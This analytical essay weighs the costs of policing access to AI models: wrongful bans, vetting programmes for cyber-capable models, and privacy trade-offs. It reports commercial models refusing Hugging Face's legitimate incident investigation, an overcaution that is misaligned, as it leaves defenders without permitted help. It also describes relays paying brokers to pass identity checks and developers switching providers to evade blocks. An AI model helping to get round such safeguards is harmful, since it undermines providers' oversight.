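Most of the people harmed by the policing of AI access never diverted anything. Providers ban some of them by mistake, and others fail the vetting or live in countries that providers won't serve. The published figures are poor because providers report how many accounts they ban but not how many of the owners were honest.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the July and January editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. In the second half of 2024, users won about 1,500 of 36,000 appeals, or 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The share of successful appeals may have risen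 because Anthropic is making more mistakes or because it has become more willing to admit them.

None of these percentages is an error rate. The bans cover every kind of policy breach, and many of the accounts presumably belonged to relays that registered them in bulk and would never appeal. Honest users may not bother to appeal either. If one wrongly banned user in four appealed and won, there were about 168,000 wrongful bans, or 1.5% of the total. If only one in twenty did, there were 840,000, or 7%. The higher figure isn't absurd, because even a fairly accurate detector flags many honest accounts when diversion is rare. Anthropic could estimate the true rate by reviewing a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

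Users can be banned even after passing an identity check. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one of the reasons, so a British engineer who signed up on a trip to Shanghai could be banned. Banned users on ordinary plans can still log in to export their data, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Google's customers have had similar trouble. In a thread on its developer forum, *[URGENT] Paid AI Pro Subscriber Locked Out (403 ToS) for 10+ Days*, paying users complained that their appeals went unanswered after a wave of bans over third-party tools. One said he used neither of the tools that others blamed. A reply, apparently from Google, then announced an automatic unban for every affected account. Some of these users may well have broken the terms, but they still lost a service they were paying for.

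### Defenders who look like attackers

The best-documented harm to a legitimate user happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In July 2026 an AI-driven attack got into its systems, and its security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

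The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually take days. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that the model was Chinese and that Hugging Face turned to it only after trying others. The model's maker, Z.AI, is on the US Entity List.

Safeguards like these target misuse rather than diversion, but they determine what an honest user loses by not being vetted. Hugging Face said the episode wasn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. Applying for vetted access once an attack has begun is probably too late, because Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, and Hugging Face's attacker moved through several of the company's systems in a weekend.

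OpenAI also acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that its systems may mistake security work for an attack and reroute it to an older model, GPT-5.2, though it expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. That could still be a large portion of security work, but OpenAI doesn't give that figure. OpenAI may also temporarily limit access to its specialised cyber models while it reviews suspicious activity.

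Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, makes the defenders' complaint most forcefully. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the stricter safeguards Anthropic added after the June shutdown switch routine debugging to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She has an interest in the matter because she sells services to defenders, but she also has direct experience with this kind of mistake. She helped renegotiate an international export control on hacking software whose first version would have required licences for sharing urgent information about attacks.

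### Failing the vetting

In October 2026 Anthropic opened a broader application route for its restricted cyber abilities. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only the lowest. An independent researcher who writes exploits for a living therefore can't apply for Red Team Access, however good their record, but a new company with two employees can apply.

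Start-ups that sell software face a different barrier, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products such as vulnerability scanners, even if customers never see the model's raw output. It will consider a managed service, in which the licensee's own staff run the model and the customer receives only a report or a patch. Excluding products is a sensible precaution against diversion, but it favours consultancies over anyone trying to automate the same work.

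Some applicants may lose out because of where they are. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation operates in, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. An honest firm can't do much about its government's powers. For Specialized Access, the US government takes part in each review.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects this kind of exclusion to become normal. His *Cut Off* describes start-ups and allied governments searching the first list of Mythos partners and finding only a limited selection of US companies. He predicts that shortages of computing power and American trade tactics will restrict access further. Anthropic has widened access since he wrote. In June it added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Introducing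 Project Glasswing* says the project is also meant to help the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many applicants it turns down, so outsiders can't tell how common refusals are.

Stricter policing burdens people in barred countries in other ways. A student in Shanghai who uses a relay lets its operator read every prompt and may get much worse answers than the official service would give.

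### Identity documents and stored prompts

Users who qualify give up some privacy. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Persona checks users' government IDs, while Anthropic remains the data controller, legally responsible for how the data are used. OpenAI also uses Persona for Daybreak, so a breach at Persona could expose the personal data of security staff at both companies' customers.

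The stored prompts may be more sensitive than the IDs. A security firm's prompts can describe unfixed flaws in a client's software, and a thief who stole them would have a list of targets. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default so that the company can look for misuse. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, it exempts some organisations that already use its strongest models without retention. For Hugging Face, one advantage of GLM-5.2 was that no attacker data or credentials left Hugging Face's own servers.

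### What licensees pay to comply

Anthropic's Defense users have until 15 December 2026 to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and stop using API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. A company that wants to offer managed services must apply separately for each one, confirm six security commitments and get a company officer to sign off.

No provider or licensee has published what this work costs. The cost probably falls hardest on small firms, because much of it is the same for five users as for five hundred. If key management and staff checks cost $10,000 a month, as in the earlier example of a careless leak, they would take 12% of the revenue of a consultancy that earns $1 million a year, but a negligible share of a large bank's.

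### Two comparisons from medicine

The 2022 opioid settlement required the three big US drug distributors to limit how much of each controlled drug a pharmacy can buy, and to stop orders above the limit. Pharmacists have since complained that they can't fill valid prescriptions, including some for anxiety and attention deficit disorder, and that they often discover the limit only when an order fails. Keeping the limit secret stops dishonest pharmacies from ordering just below it, but it also prevents honest ones from planning. An honest pharmacy may have a good reason for unusual orders, such as being next to a cancer hospital. The complaints don't show how many patients went without medicine, but they do show that distributors tend to refuse doubtful orders when they face penalties for shipping too much and few for shipping too little. AI providers have much the same incentive to refuse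 when in doubt.

Methadone treatment for opioid addiction provides evidence on what happens when regulators loosen a control. Before 2020, most US patients had to visit a clinic almost daily and take their dose under supervision, partly because people can sell methadone and an overdose can kill. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the federal government let clinics send stable patients home with up to 28 days of doses, and less stable patients with up to 14.

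Researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institute on Drug Abuse compared overdose deaths before and after the change. The share involving methadone fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021, but fentanyl was killing many more people by then, which would lower methadone's share even if methadone deaths had stayed level. Deaths involving methadone jumped in March 2020, along with other overdose deaths, but didn't keep rising as patients took more doses home. These results call for caution because England also relaxed supervision that spring, and methadone deaths rose there, mostly among people who had no prescription for it.

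The US made its looser rules permanent in 2024. The old rule had made hundreds of thousands of patients travel daily for decades, and only an emergency led anyone to test how much diversion it prevented. An AI provider could run a similar test without an emergency by dropping a check for a random sample of ordinary accounts and seeing whether more of them turned up in relays. It shouldn't try this with a gated model, where a single failure could be serious.

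### Does each check just create a trade in evading it?

Identity checks on Claude accounts created work for evaders, since brokers pay Indonesians up to about $3 to pass them. The checks could be useful if they made diverted access more expensive or harder to get, but $3 is only 1.5% of the price of a $200 subscription, so the checks alone would barely affect what a relay charges.

Quick bans should hurt a relay much more. If the provider closes each account after six days and gives no refund, a relay needs five subscriptions for a month's service and pays $1,000 instead of $200, plus $12 for the extra face checks.

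Nobody has published relay prices from before and after a new check, which would be the obvious test of whether checks reduce supply. Qian's survey of the trade in 2026 still found discounts of 70–90%, which doesn't suggest a shortage. The rise in Anthropic's bans doesn't settle the question either, because bans can rise while use stays the same if relays replace each banned account within hours.

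Unlicensed users can also move to another company's model. Moussouris says that when Fable and Mythos were shut off in June, Chinese developers who had been distilling them moved on to GPT-5.5 and other strong models. She gives no data, though US agencies also allege that these developers switched routes when a provider blocked one. Fable was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks, so other providers could test her claim by checking whether suspicious traffic on their services rose during that time.

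For ordinary models, the evidence points mostly to displacement, with little sign of higher prices or less use. Displacement is sometimes the intended result. If a programmer in Beijing gives up Claude for a Chinese model, Anthropic's regional restriction has worked. Gated models have no visible market to measure.

### How long does a licence protect anything?

A different objection is that if anyone can soon download an open-weight model with the same abilities, policing access to the original only delays the spread of those abilities. Three estimates from 2026 quantify the delay.

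| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimate combines many tests into one index, on which open models trailed closed ones by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured hacking ability. It found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. The simulated networks had no active defenders,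 and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks.

AISI concludes that the gap has narrowed, since it had measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is near the top of AISI's newer range. The two organisations use different tests, and there are still too few models to be confident about the trend.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open model would match it between August and November. That may be too soon, because Mythos was an unusually large jump. Schneier (2026) writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat jumps like this one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation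 (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

By the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. This is easier than finding a flaw from scratch, since the fix shows where to look. But access restrictions are meant to keep this kind of help from attackers, and no provider can suspend the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer.

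A licence therefore seems to protect a cyber ability for about half a year, perhaps longer after a big jump. Stopping distillation might extend that, if open models depend on it as much as the US agencies claim. Slow vetting shortens the head start. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June started eight weeks after the first group, so they got only about half to three-quarters of the head start, assuming open models lag by four to seven months.

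### The case against licensing, and whether a delay is enough

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues against requiring licences to build advanced models. It points out that malicious developers can ignore the requirement, so a government would have to monitor the data centres where people train models. This monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 15 months. Narayanan and Kapoor think licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" and would require ever more intrusive surveillance to maintain.

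They also think licensing would make AI less safe by concentrating it in a few companies. If thousands of applications run on the same model, a weakness in that model affects all of them. The licensed companies would gain political influence too, and could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

The enforcement argument is weaker against licences to use a model, because a provider can refuse a request on its own server without monitoring anyone's data centre. The point about time applies to both kinds of licence, and the open-weight estimates suggest that "a few years" was an overestimate. The concentration argument also applies to licences to use a model, since vetting gives the best security tools to organisations that were already large and well connected.

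Even a few months may be enough for defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Glasswing's first partners used that time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview also flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it estimated to be serious. By the time of that report, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had carefully assessed 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared.

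Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Reviewers had assessed only 28% of the suspected open-source flaws, and the Firefox result shows that a fix can help attackers before it ships. The delay is worth much more if software makers use it to ship fixes faster than if they only add to their backlog of flaws.

This is a good argument for temporary gates, and it answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about time. It doesn't justify keeping a gate once an open model can do the same work. From then on, an attacker can download the open model, while honest users of the closed model still have to hand over their IDs and wait for approval. Providers could avoid this by promising to relax a restriction when an independent tester such as AISI finds that open models have caught up.
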